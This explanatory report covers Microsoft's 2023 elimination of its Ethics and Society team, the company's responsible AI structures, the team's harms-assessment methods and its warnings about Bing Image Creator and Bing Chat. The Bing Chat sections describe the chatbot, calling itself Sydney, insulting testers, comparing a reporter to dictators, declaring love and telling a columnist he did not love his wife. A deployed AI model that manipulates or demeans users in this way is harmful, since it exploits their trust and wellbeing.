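# Microsoft's 2023 layoff of its Ethics and Society team

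## What the Ethics and Society team did at Microsoft

In March 2023 Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team, a group of designers, engineers, researchers and ethicists who helped product groups find and reduce the harms their AI products might cause. The team had seven people left, down from about 30 in 2020. The technology newsletter Platformer broke the story in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. At the time, Microsoft was putting models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, into its Bing search engine and much of its other software.

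Ethics and Society was one of several groups at Microsoft working on what the company calls responsible AI. The others remained after the layoff, so its effect depends on what work only this team did.

### Advice, rules and design work

The oldest of the groups is the Aether Committee, an internal advisory body. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016, according to the *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website. Its members come from research, engineering, law and policy. They advise senior leaders on new problems, and working groups focus on subjects such as fairness or reliability. Aether also organises longer studies of new technology. In one, staff from across the company examined a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and advised product teams months before the model became generally available.

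Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and some of Aether's functions moved there. In its 2020 statement *Our approach to responsible AI*, Microsoft gave the office four jobs: setting internal rules, preparing staff and customers to follow them, reviewing sensitive cases, and working on public policy.

The main rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard, which the office wrote with Aether's experts. It sets goals and required actions for each of the six AI principles Microsoft published in 2018 (fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusion, transparency, and accountability), which were too general to guide engineers' daily work. Microsoft released a second version of the Standard in 2022 and reorganised the rules around models, platform services and applications in 2026 (Microsoft, *Responsible AI in 2026*, 2026).

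The office also runs the Sensitive Uses review, which Aether started. A project goes to review before deployment if its use or misuse has a significant probability of seriously injuring someone, physically or psychologically; affecting a person's legal position or access to things like credit, work or housing; or restricting human rights. These reviews have led Microsoft to decline some customer projects and limit others. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, along with nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features.

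Ethics and Society worked more directly on products. A former member told Platformer that colleagues would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and not know how they applied. The former member said the team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed. Its members met with people who had been building something for months, asked who it could hurt, and worked out changes to the design or the terms of sale.

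### Origins and place in the company

Arathi Sethumadhavan, the team's head of user research, recalled in *Episode #185* of The PolicyViz Podcast, recorded in 2020, that the team took its final form around April 2018. Its manager had already led a similar group. The team was part of Microsoft's cloud and AI business, whose products it examined.

Sethumadhavan had a doctorate in engineering psychology and had worked on aviation and medical devices before joining. She worked with designers, project managers and engineers, and, according to other accounts of the team, psychologists and philosophers. The mix was useful because, in Sethumadhavan's view, interviewing people whom a product might affect takes different training from engineering or data science. She expected engineers and data scientists to think about harms, but left the interviews and surveys to the user researchers.

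Sethumadhavan described a "formal handshake" with the leaders of each product group before work began, and said that her team worked closely with groups that showed strong interest. This suggests that the team's influence depended on the product groups' agreement. Microsoft did not mention Ethics and Society in its 2020 statement of who governed AI at the company. The World Economic Forum, which studied Microsoft's arrangements together with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, named three other groups as central in *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech*: Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and RAISE, an engineering group that helped engineers adopt responsible AI tools. Neither description gives Ethics and Society a fixed role in approving products, although two of the methods that the Forum singled out as useful came from the team's toolkit.

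Companies can organise this kind of work through a central team that serves many products or through staff embedded in individual product groups. Microsoft used both, in what it calls a hub-and-spoke model. The spokes include the Responsible AI Champs, employees whom managers nominate to advise their own part of the company. Champs raise awareness, help colleagues follow the rules and pass difficult cases upward. They do this in addition to their full-time jobs, and Microsoft describes their task as informing decision-makers "instead of policing". Some engineering groups have also set up their own dedicated teams. The World Economic Forum reported that in Microsoft's Cognition group, each employee agreed a personal responsible AI goal with a manager during the twice-yearly performance review.

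A central team can employ specialists whom no single product would keep busy and can apply lessons from one product to the next, but as an outsider it depends on product teams' cooperation. An embedded specialist knows the product and hears about decisions early, but may report to the manager who has promised a release date. The number of people with "responsible AI" in their duties is therefore a poor measure of safety capacity, meaning the people, time and authority a company has for finding and fixing harms. A Champ with a few spare hours counts the same as a full-time user researcher.

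### The published methods

Ethics and Society turned some of its working practices into a public toolkit, which had three methods at launch. The team's leader introduced it in *Responsible innovation*, a Microsoft article for designers.

Judgment Call is a card game. Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy (2019), in *Judgment Call the Game*, presented it as a combination of value sensitive design, which starts from what affected people care about, and design fiction, which treats an imagined product as if it existed. UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, an entry in an online collection of ethics methods, gives the sequence of play:

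1. The team picks a real product or invents a scenario.
2. Players list the people with a stake in it, including those it affects indirectly and those it excludes.
3. Each player draws cards that assign a rating, a stakeholder and one of Microsoft's ethical principles.
4. The player writes a review of the product as that stakeholder, with that rating and that principle in mind.
5. The players read out their reviews and discuss them.

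Someone who draws cards for a low rating, a voice actor and transparency might write an angry review as an actor who hears their own voice in an advertisement they never recorded. An engineer can freely criticise a colleague's product because the card requires it. The reviews are imagined, and Microsoft warned that the exercise could not replace research with actual users.

Harms Modeling is more systematic. The team leader compared it to threat modeling, the routine in which security engineers map how an attacker might get into a system. In Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* the exercise begins with the people involved: customers, others whom the product affects, and groups such as children or ethnic minorities who often bear unusual costs. For customers and non-customers alike, the product team asks what they value, how they should benefit and how the technology could harm them.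 It then writes short statements of possible harm for four situations. For a product that copies voices, they might look like this:

- **Intended use:** a company uses a synthetic voice in its advertising, and the actor who supplied the original loses work.
- **Unintended use:** a customer tries to use the product for medical advice, and listeners trust the realistic voice too much.
- **System error:** the voice mispronounces an instruction, and a listener acts on the wrong one.
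- **Misuse:** a fraudster imitates an executive and persuades an employee to transfer money.

The team next rates each type of harm by severity, scale, probability and frequency, and rates its overall potential as low, moderate or high. A sample assessment from Microsoft covers ten types of harm in four categories.

| Category | Rated high | Rated moderate | Rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of injury | Emotional or psychological distress | – | Physical or infrastructure damage |
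| Denial of consequential services | – | – | Lost opportunities; economic loss |
| Infringement on human rights | Loss of privacy | Loss of dignity | Loss of liberty; environmental impact |
| Erosion of social and democratic structures | Manipulation | Social detriment | – |

These ratings are qualitative judgments made without a formula, and two teams could reasonably disagree about them. They help a team decide which problems to work on first.

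Community Jury involves people from the affected community, whom product teams only imagine in the other two methods. It adapts the citizens' jury, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate on a policy question. Organisers choose jurors who reflect the community the technology will serve in age, gender, ethnicity, disability and other respects. Engineers, designers and project managers explain the product and answer questions. A neutral moderator then leads a discussion in which jurors and product staff try to find solutions together. Microsoft recommended sessions of at least an hour and a half to three hours. Decision-makers hear the jurors directly, whereas in a focus group a researcher typically collects opinions and reports them later. Sethumadhavan thought much of the method's persuasive force came from this direct contact, because product teams found it hard to dismiss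 an objection they had heard in person.

There is little evidence that anyone outside Microsoft used the toolkit. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, included Community Jury in its catalogue of AI tools as *Responsible innovation toolkit*, but the entry has no examples of anyone using it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, did adapt Microsoft's list of harms to assess its technical standard for recording where images and videos come from, but Microsoft helped found the coalition, so this is not quite independent adoption. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* toolkit page still offered all three methods in 2024, but by May 2026 it listed only harms modeling, as an "informal framework".

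### Custom Voice

The best-documented example of the team's work is Custom Voice, also called Custom Neural Voice, a service that creates a synthetic copy of a person's voice. Sethumadhavan said 500 to 1,000 recorded utterances were enough to create a copy. The resulting "voice font" could speak sentences the person had never said.

Sharon Lo, a product manager on the team, described its work on a synthetic voice product to Brown Alumni Magazine in 2020. The team used a harms framework that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and asked which groups the product might hurt, directly or indirectly. Lo and her colleagues worried that synthetic voices would spread misinformation, and wondered whether people would stop trusting real speech once convincing imitations became common. A more immediate problem was that the product could take work from voice actors, so the team talked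 to them.

Sethumadhavan described the research more fully on the PolicyViz Podcast. Her team also interviewed people with speech impairments, who could benefit greatly from a synthetic voice, and wrote guidelines for serving them. In separate studies, the team tested ways to tell listeners that a voice was artificial. Making the voice sound more robotic didn't work well, because listeners found a poor imitation disturbing. But when a voice was very realistic, people tended to assume that the system was also competent. The team therefore advised against realistic voices in certain situations, even with disclosure.

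These findings led Microsoft to sell the service only to companies it had vetted. Those companies had to verify that they had the voice actor's written and informed consent, and had to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. A company later asked to recreate the voices of people who had died. Lo's team decided against it because the dead could not have known that such a technology would exist and so could not have agreed to it. Lo admitted that making such decisions made her somewhat uncomfortable, and she sometimes wondered who she was to make them.

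Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, an article announcing the service's general availability, confirms most of the restrictions. Microsoft said customers had to apply for access and disclose that the voice was synthetic. It had also added a check in which the actor records a statement acknowledging the project, and software compares that recording with the training audio before the customer can begin building the voice. One approved customer, AT&T, used the service to let visitors to a Dallas shop talk with Bugs Bunny.

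The case is good evidence that ethics work at Microsoft could change a commercial product and turn a customer away, but weaker evidence of which team deserves the credit. Lo and Sethumadhavan were describing their own team's work, and Lo is the only source for the refusal. Microsoft did not mention Ethics and Society in its announcement. It quoted Sarah Bird, the responsible AI lead for the division that built the service, whose job was to help product teams there develop their features responsibly. Some of the safeguards may have come from Bird's group, or from both groups together.

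The restrictions lasted, whoever designed them. Speech Technology's *Microsoft Reins in Its Voice Capabilities* reported that Microsoft included the voice service in a wider policy of limited access when it updated the Responsible AI Standard in 2022. In June 2026, more than three years after the layoff, Microsoft still listed limited access and disclosure guidelines for custom voice. A consent check can keep running without the people who thought of it, but no existing rule covered the request about the dead, so somebody had to decide what to do.

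### The commercial setting in early 2023

Neither Lo nor Sethumadhavan mentioned a rival's release or a deadline when describing Custom Voice. But by early 2023, Microsoft was racing its rivals in AI. It had invested about $11 billion in OpenAI, Platformer reported, and was adding the startup's technology across its business. On February 7, it relaunched Bing with a chatbot that used an OpenAI model, directly challenging Google.

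Microsoft told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. At that rate, gaining five and a half points would produce annual revenue equal to its entire investment in OpenAI. This put Microsoft under strong competitive pressure to release products before a rival could win the users. In March, the company said that Bing had reached 100 million daily active users, a third of them new since the relaunch. By then, the remaining members of Ethics and Society were working on the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

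## How the team was cut and how Microsoft explained it

Microsoft dismantled Ethics and Society in two steps, five months apart. An executive was recorded telling the team the reason for the first step. The motive for the second is much less certain, because the only evidence is the recollections of anonymous staff and the company's own statements.

### The October 2022 reorganisation

In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, then met its members, and Platformer later obtained audio of the meeting. Montgomery said that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wanted OpenAI's newest models and their successors in customers' hands as fast as possible, and that the pressure from them was "very very high". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other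 parts of the organisation.

One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider. The employee accepted that there were business issues, but said that the team had always cared about Microsoft's impact on society and that the company's negative impacts had been significant. Montgomery declined, saying that the pressures remained the same and that the team didn't have the view that he had. When others asked about the team's future, he said it was "evolving" and would not go away. He said that individual product teams would do more of the work, and that the central hub would pass its abilities and responsibilities down to them.

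Montgomery told the team it was moving into the product teams for the sake of speed. In the passages Platformer quoted, he did not argue that product teams would do the ethics work better.

Montgomery's remarks are the best evidence in the case. He was the responsible executive, and he was talking privately to the people affected, months before any press coverage. But he was relaying what Nadella and Scott wanted, and a manager delivering bad news has some reason to blame his superiors. He named no rival in the quoted passages. The connection to competitors came from members of the team, who told Platformer that leaders lost interest in long-term thinking as Microsoft concentrated on shipping AI tools faster than its competitors.

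The October 2022 reorganisation that cut the team came about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, so it was not a reaction to the release. Platformer reported that the final layoff, on March 6, 2023, came about five months after the reorganisation, which places the reorganisation in early October.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Chambers, a writer for Technology Record, that the company had received "an exciting new model" from OpenAI in the summer of 2022. Microsoft immediately assembled a group to test the raw model's capabilities and limits. Executives were therefore pushing for speed before the public race began, probably because they saw a chance to get ahead of Google. This was still competitive pressure, but it differed from the alarm that spread through the industry that winter. Crampton's account also suggests that Microsoft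 was testing the technology in the same months that it was hurrying to sell it.

### The March 2023 layoff

Most of the team transferred to other jobs at Microsoft. The remaining members said they were too few to carry out their plans easily. In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would cut 10,000 jobs across the company.

On March 6 the remaining members received an invitation to a Teams call at 11:30 that morning, Pacific time, for a "business critical update" from Montgomery. On the call they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. Platformer published the story on March 13 (Hein, 2023, *Microsoft Cuts AI Ethics and Society Team as Part of Layoffs*). Some accounts, including Fortune (2023), date the team's end to January, apparently because the cut was part of the layoffs Microsoft announced that month.

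Montgomery's October explanation may also have applied in March, since Microsoft had relaunched Bing with a chatbot four weeks earlier and the pressure to ship had hardly eased. But the general layoffs are a plausible explanation by themselves. Redmond Channel Partner (2023) noted that Microsoft had sometimes eliminated entire teams in the same round of layoffs, including those behind AltspaceVR, a virtual-reality meeting place, and the Mixed Reality Toolkit, a set of tools for developers. Microsoft cut those two teams even though neither was in a position to slow down an AI release.

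The two explanations are also compatible. The October decision left a team of seven whose responsibilities were already moving elsewhere, and a division that has to cut jobs will look first at a team like that. The rush to release OpenAI's models may have weakened the team and cost cutting may then have eliminated it, though no published document confirms this.

In an email from the same month, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things that could be fixed later. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*, by Nico Grant and Karen Weise, reported the email in The New York Times in April 2023. Ethics and Society existed largely to find problems before release, so the email comes close to rejecting the team's purpose. But Schillace was writing about the AI race in general, and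 nothing connects him with the decision to close the team. The email shows what at least one executive thought, but it is weak evidence of why seven people lost their jobs.

The staff who spoke to Platformer thought the loss was serious. One said it left a gap in the user experience and "holistic design" of AI products, and that Microsoft had exposed both the business and people to risk. These staff had lost their jobs or their colleagues, and because they were anonymous, readers cannot tell what each was in a position to know. Microsoft later confirmed the main facts of their story: the transfers in 2022, the closure that followed and the number of people affected. Their account of events is therefore reliable, but evidence from the products is needed to support their prediction of harm.

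### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft first responded with a short statement to Platformer, saying it was committed to developing AI safely and responsibly and did so by investing in people, processes and partnerships. It said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its AI principles into practice. It thanked Ethics and Society for "trailblazing work". The company also told Platformer that its overall investment in responsibility work was growing. The statement contained no figures and no reason for closing the team.

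In a Washington Post article at the end of March, republished by the website Prasashan, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said that fewer than 10 people had lost their jobs and that some former team members now worked in the company's other responsible AI groups. He added that Microsoft had "hundreds of people working on these issues across the company".

The full explanation came on May 1, 2023, seven weeks after the story broke, when Crampton published Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*. Crampton ran the Office of Responsible AI. She wrote that Microsoft had made two changes in 2022, before it closed the team:

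- It made "critical new investments" in the team responsible for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models.
- It moved former members of Ethics and Society into user research and design teams, to give those teams specialist expertise.

Microsoft then made what Crampton called the "hard decision to wind down the remainder", which affected seven people. She said the company's experience of which organisational structures worked best had guided the decision. Elsewhere in the post, she wrote that Microsoft had learned that a single team or discipline could not meet its objectives for responsible AI, so it spread the work across the company, as it already did for privacy, security and accessibility. Each core business group had senior leaders in charge of responsible AI, alongside the network of Responsible AI Champs.

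Parts of this reply hold up well. Montgomery had told the team in October that the work would move into product groups, so the idea predated the bad publicity. Microsoft had started the network of Champs even earlier, in 2020. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's AI ethics team until Elon Musk laid her off in November 2022, told the Post that integrating ethics work more closely into product development could have upsides if companies like Microsoft were serious about it.

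Crampton attributed the change to lessons about organisation, whereas Montgomery had attributed it to pressure from top executives to release products. Both could be true, since a company may believe that embedded staff work better and also like that they cause less delay. But Montgomery's account of the motive for the October cut deserves more weight, because Crampton was defending the company in public after weeks of criticism and he was not speaking to the public.

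Crampton's argument also has a gap. If one team cannot do all the work, that is a good reason to add embedded staff, but not to remove the central team that supports them. Microsoft kept other central groups, including Crampton's own office. Closing this one made sense only if other teams had taken over its work, and the post gives little evidence of that. Crampton did not say how many members had moved, how much of their time in the new jobs went to studying harms, or what the new money for the Azure OpenAI team paid for.

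### What the headcounts measure

According to Crampton's post, nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI. Of these, 129, or about 37 percent, did so full time, and for the rest it was "a core part of their jobs". The seven people laid off were 2 percent of the total and about 5 percent of the full-time staff. By this measure the March layoff was small, and the summary people sometimes give, "Microsoft fired its AI ethicists", is wrong.

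The amount of work behind the larger number depends on the part-timers' hours, which Microsoft did not publish. The total would equal about 173 full-time posts if the roughly 220 part-timers spent a fifth of their time on responsible AI, and about 240 if they spent half.

Crampton promised to hire more people and to assign more of the existing staff to the work full time. In its first annual transparency report, in May 2024, Microsoft said that the group had grown by 16.6 percent in the second half of 2023, from 350 to more than 400. More than half now worked on responsible AI full time, which means at least 200 people, compared with 129 a year earlier. That increase is many times larger than the number laid off. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) pointed out that some of the growth came from giving existing employees new duties. Reassigned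 staff can be as useful as new hires, although they may start with less training in the subject.

Microsoft also said it had added champions in its engineering groups and full-time employees working on centralised infrastructure, launch reviews and red teaming, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. So the company was expanding its central teams for testing and review within months of closing another central team, while designers and user researchers went to the product groups.

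The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, criticized the new total as inflated. Its *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) assumed that the 400 people amounted to about 300 full-time posts and compared this with an outside estimate that Microsoft had 7,133 AI employees in March 2023. On those assumptions, at most 4 percent of the company's AI workforce was working on responsibility. The group also argued that Microsoft defined the work too broadly, because some of the research in the transparency report, such as a study of when programmers find code suggestions most helpful, looked more like market research than safety research.

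That is a fair criticism of the category, but another of the group's examples was mistaken. It cited "accelerating scientific discovery" as work the responsible AI team had been doing. In Microsoft's report, the phrase describes one goal of a programme that gives academics access to AI models, not the work of the 400 employees.

Headcount doesn't measure a team's authority. Ten people who can delay a release may prevent more harm than a hundred who can only advise. Even at its largest, Ethics and Society could only advise, because it depended on the product groups' agreement. Montgomery rejected its members' objections to their own reorganisation.

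Scott, one of the two executives whom Montgomery named as the source of the pressure for speed, also chaired, with Brad Smith, the Responsible AI Council, which oversees responsible AI work across the company. Crampton presented this joint leadership as a sign of commitment, and it does give her staff direct access to someone who can change a product. But if a review threatens a release that Scott wants, he has an interest in both sides of the dispute.

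Five current and former employees told The New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow the guidelines of its Office of Responsible AI. Crampton responded that experts from across the company had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the training data. This answers a narrower complaint about one product and does not settle whether other groups followed the guidelines. Five sources are better than one, but these were also anonymous, and so few people can't establish how often a company of Microsoft's size broke its own guidelines. Their claim is a reason to look for records of what the office required and what product groups then did.

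### The Office of Responsible AI since the layoff

The office has grown in importance since 2023, and Crampton still leads Microsoft's work on responsible AI. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the office decides which new policies the company needs, drafts them with researchers, engineers and lawyers, and manages the network of embedded staff. The network has become more formal, with a corporate vice president now accountable for each group's compliance, a division lead running the daily work, and lead champions keeping their teams informed.

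Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's internal IT division, describes the review process for a project. Engineers register it during the design phase and name the champion who will review it. Their answers to the first questions determine which requirements apply. Before release, they complete a longer assessment of the data the system uses, the harms it might cause and the measures they have taken against those harms. Experts from the Office of Responsible AI, security, privacy and other teams examine sensitive projects and those that use generative AI. A project can go live once it has met all the requirements.

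On paper this is more authority than Ethics and Society ever had, because a product group can't decline the review. But the work is different, because the engineers who built the product write the first description of its possible harms and reviewers respond to it. Interviews like those the old team held with voice actors for Custom Voice happen only if a product group employs a researcher to do them and gives that person the time. Fortune noted at the time of the layoff that Microsoft still had an office for rules and principles, but no central team of ethicists dedicated to researching potential harms.

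The office has taken on at least one task that resembles the old team's work of writing rules where none existed. By 2024 a group within the office was giving product teams early guidance on risks that existing policy did not cover. In 2025 the office turned this into an Emerging Technologies programme, which has examined AI systems that remember past conversations and agents that operate a computer for the user.

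The latest figures, from Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), show that the office has handled more than 1,900 submissions for Sensitive Uses review since 2019, about a quarter of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30 percent of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features. Microsoft has also changed its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which could give employees like those who spoke to the Times a formal way to complain. Smith and Scott still lead the council, which meets quarterly.

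The pressure to move quickly also remains. In Axios' *Microsoft's need for AI speed* (2025), Jay Parikh, who leads much of Microsoft's AI engineering, described the work as "all about speed", meaning learning faster than rivals. So the office works under much the same demands that Montgomery described to Ethics and Society. The number of reviews shows how busy the office is, but a better test of its authority would be how often it has delayed or changed a release against the wishes of the group that built the product.

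## The team's warnings and the products Microsoft released

Ethics and Society advised on two products that Microsoft released in the team's last months: Bing Image Creator in October 2022 and Bing Chat in February 2023. Employees raised concerns about both in writing before release.

### Bing Image Creator

Image Creator uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to turn written descriptions into pictures. Researchers on the team tested it in 2022 and described the risks in a memo, parts of which Platformer published. They found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". This meant anyone could imitate an artist's work in seconds without paying the artist.

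OpenAI had changed its terms that year to give users full ownership of the images they made. The researchers thought this was ethically suspect if the model had in effect copied someone's work. They also thought few artists had agreed to let OpenAI use their work as training data. Getty Images, a picture agency, made a similar complaint in February 2023 when it sued Stability AI, the maker of a competing image generator, over more than 12 million of Getty's images.

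Much of the memo was about Microsoft's own interests. The researchers wrote that complaints from artists could damage the brand and that the company should deal with the risk before that happened. Because the team could only advise, it had good reason to stress a risk to Microsoft, which product groups might find harder to ignore than harm to artists.

Their suggestions included blocking the names of living artists in prompts, or building a marketplace where someone who searched for an artist's name would see that artist's work for sale. Blocking names would have been much easier, although users could have evaded the block by misspelling a name or describing a style. The marketplace would have been a new business, so Microsoft's failure to build one before launch is weak evidence of how it regarded the team.

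Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in its test countries without adopting either measure. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts could be true, since the employees referred to two specific measures and Microsoft did not say what it had changed. The memo may have had some effect, but there is no sign that it stopped users from imitating living artists by name.

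By contrast, Microsoft had accepted limits on who could buy Custom Voice. It may have treated the two products differently for commercial reasons. Microsoft could sell synthetic voices to fewer companies and still have a business, but blocking artists' names would have prevented a popular kind of request in a new consumer product. The team's size probably wasn't the reason, because the researchers wrote the memo before the October launch and so, most likely, before that month's reorganisation.

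OpenAI adopted a version of the block a year later. When it announced DALL-E 3 in September 2023, it said the model would decline requests for images in the style of a living artist, and Microsoft moved Image Creator to that model the next month. This suggests that the proposal was workable, but not that the memo influenced OpenAI, since artists had already been complaining publicly about image generators for some time.

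Complaints about the tool's safety continued. In March 2024 Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to the company's board and to the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. Microsoft by then called the tool Copilot Designer. According to Fortune (2024), Jones had spent three months trying to get his concerns addressed. He had tested the tool and found that it sometimes added harmful content to harmless requests. WHDH reported that the prompt "car accident", for example, tended to produce some pictures that included a sexually objectified woman. Jones also objected that Microsoft marketed the tool as safe for children.

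Jones said he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, and that the company had refused. He also alleged that Microsoft's lawyers had blocked his attempts to warn the public about weaknesses in DALL-E 3, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. Microsoft said it had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels. CNBC, which broke the story, reported within days that Microsoft had started blocking some of the problematic prompts.

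The company made these changes only after the press coverage, a year after it had closed Ethics and Society. Nobody can say whether the team would have found the same faults earlier. But more testers would not necessarily have helped, because Jones found a problem and could not get the remedy he wanted. The memo had also identified a problem without leading to the remedy it proposed.

### Early warnings about Bing Chat

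The first known warnings about the planned chatbot date from about May 2022, when ethicists and other employees wrote in several internal documents that the technology behind it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of society. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of the New York Times report that revealed Schillace's email, describes these documents. The reporters did not say how many of the employees who wrote them belonged to Ethics and Society.

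These warnings were about language models in general, and they came before Microsoft received OpenAI's new model that summer. They are hard to check against one product's record because nobody can measure Bing Chat's individual effect on critical thinking. Some employees made the narrower argument that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes got facts wrong. Three people involved in the work said ethics experts had asked what data OpenAI used to build its systems and had not received answers, although transparency is one of Microsoft's six principles. Crampton disputed the complaint about data and said Microsoft had connected the chatbot to Bing's search results to make it more accurate.

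After the October cut, the few remaining members of the team joined daily meetings with the Bing group as it hurried to launch. In December Montgomery wrote to them that their work remained vital and that more teams would need their help. The daily meetings gave them more access to a product's developers than many ethics advisers get, but nothing in the report indicates that they could delay the launch.

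Once Bing Chat was out, the team recorded three remaining concerns:

- Users could come to depend on it too much.
- Wrong answers could mislead them.
- People could take it for a human being, because it wrote "I" and used emojis.

Microsoft knew about these risks. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that it had Bing Chat link to its sources partly to keep users from relying too heavily on unsupported answers, and that it told users in the interface that they were dealing with AI. The team evidently thought these measures left problems unsolved. Its concern about accuracy was reasonable, since the chatbot had made factual errors even in Microsoft's own demonstration to journalists, including in summaries of financial reports.

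### The hostile conversations of February 2023

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of testers on February 7, and within days some of them had published disturbing conversations that made headlines. The chatbot repeatedly insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, and then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked with the chatbot for two hours. It called itself Sydney, an old Microsoft code name, told him it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

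Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's vice president in charge of search and AI, wrote that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce a tone the company had not intended (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one strange exchange makes another more likely. Kevin Scott told Roose something similar, and Roose admitted he had been trying to push the system beyond its usual limits.

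Microsoft responded by limiting users to five messages per conversation and 50 per day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings. Microsoft later relaxed the cap on conversation length in stages, eventually to 30 messages. A cap ends a conversation before it can drift. Microsoft added one about ten days after launch, so it could presumably have launched with one if it had foreseen the problem. But Yusuf Mehdi, another vice president, told NPR that Microsoft had not expected people to talk to the chatbot for hours about personal matters.

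Mehdi described the incidents as a handful among what were by then a million tester previews, and said the company did not regret the release. The incidents may indeed have been rare. Journalists went looking for odd behaviour, so their transcripts do not show how often ordinary users encountered it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors, but he thought Microsoft had released the product irresponsibly, given how many people would use it.

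### The earlier test in India

Scott told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*). However, Microsoft confirmed in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney outside the lab, in India, since late 2020, using earlier models.

On November 23, 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta reported on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble the ones testers received three months later. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor, and the representative who answered on the forum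 did not seem to know what the complaint was about.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said after the launch that Sydney had operated in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" about such behaviour. He later conceded that his team had missed some complaints. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, Marcus (2023) pointed to another complaint from December 5 and suggested that Microsoft had known about the behaviour and launched anyway. Willison, a software developer, guessed instead that the thread was too bizarre for anyone to have passed it to the right team. Parakhin's admission fits Willison's guess better. That explanation is a weak defence, though, because companies run public tests to collect this kind of report.

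Accounts also differ on whether anyone had approved the test. Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviews powerful new models before release. Microsoft says the two companies established the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for GPT-4. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft began the test without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that the version of Bing in India contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo said the board found out from reports of Bing behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release.

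Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Microsoft later reversed itself on the first point and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that confirmation and the findings of a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's clearance.

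Microsoft therefore no longer disputes whose model it was testing. The evidence that the board had not approved the test is also fairly strong. Kokotajlo's knowledge was second-hand, but Farrow and Marantz drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Some of their sources may have overlapped with his. It is unclear which model wrote the replies to Gupta, because Microsoft had been running older models in India for two years.

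OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the main launch. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarises a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI raised the risks of putting a chatbot built on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. OpenAI had a competing chatbot and may not have been entirely disinterested, but it had built the model and knew it better than anyone at Microsoft did.

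### The testing Microsoft did

Microsoft did a good deal of testing before the launch. In Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, Crampton said that the people who probed the raw model from the summer of 2022 had helped the company decide what safeguards a search product would need. Staff then built ways to test for and systematically measure harms specific to web search, such as hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. By November, she said, they knew how to measure these problems and could begin to reduce them. Microsoft also released the product in stages to learn from the first users.

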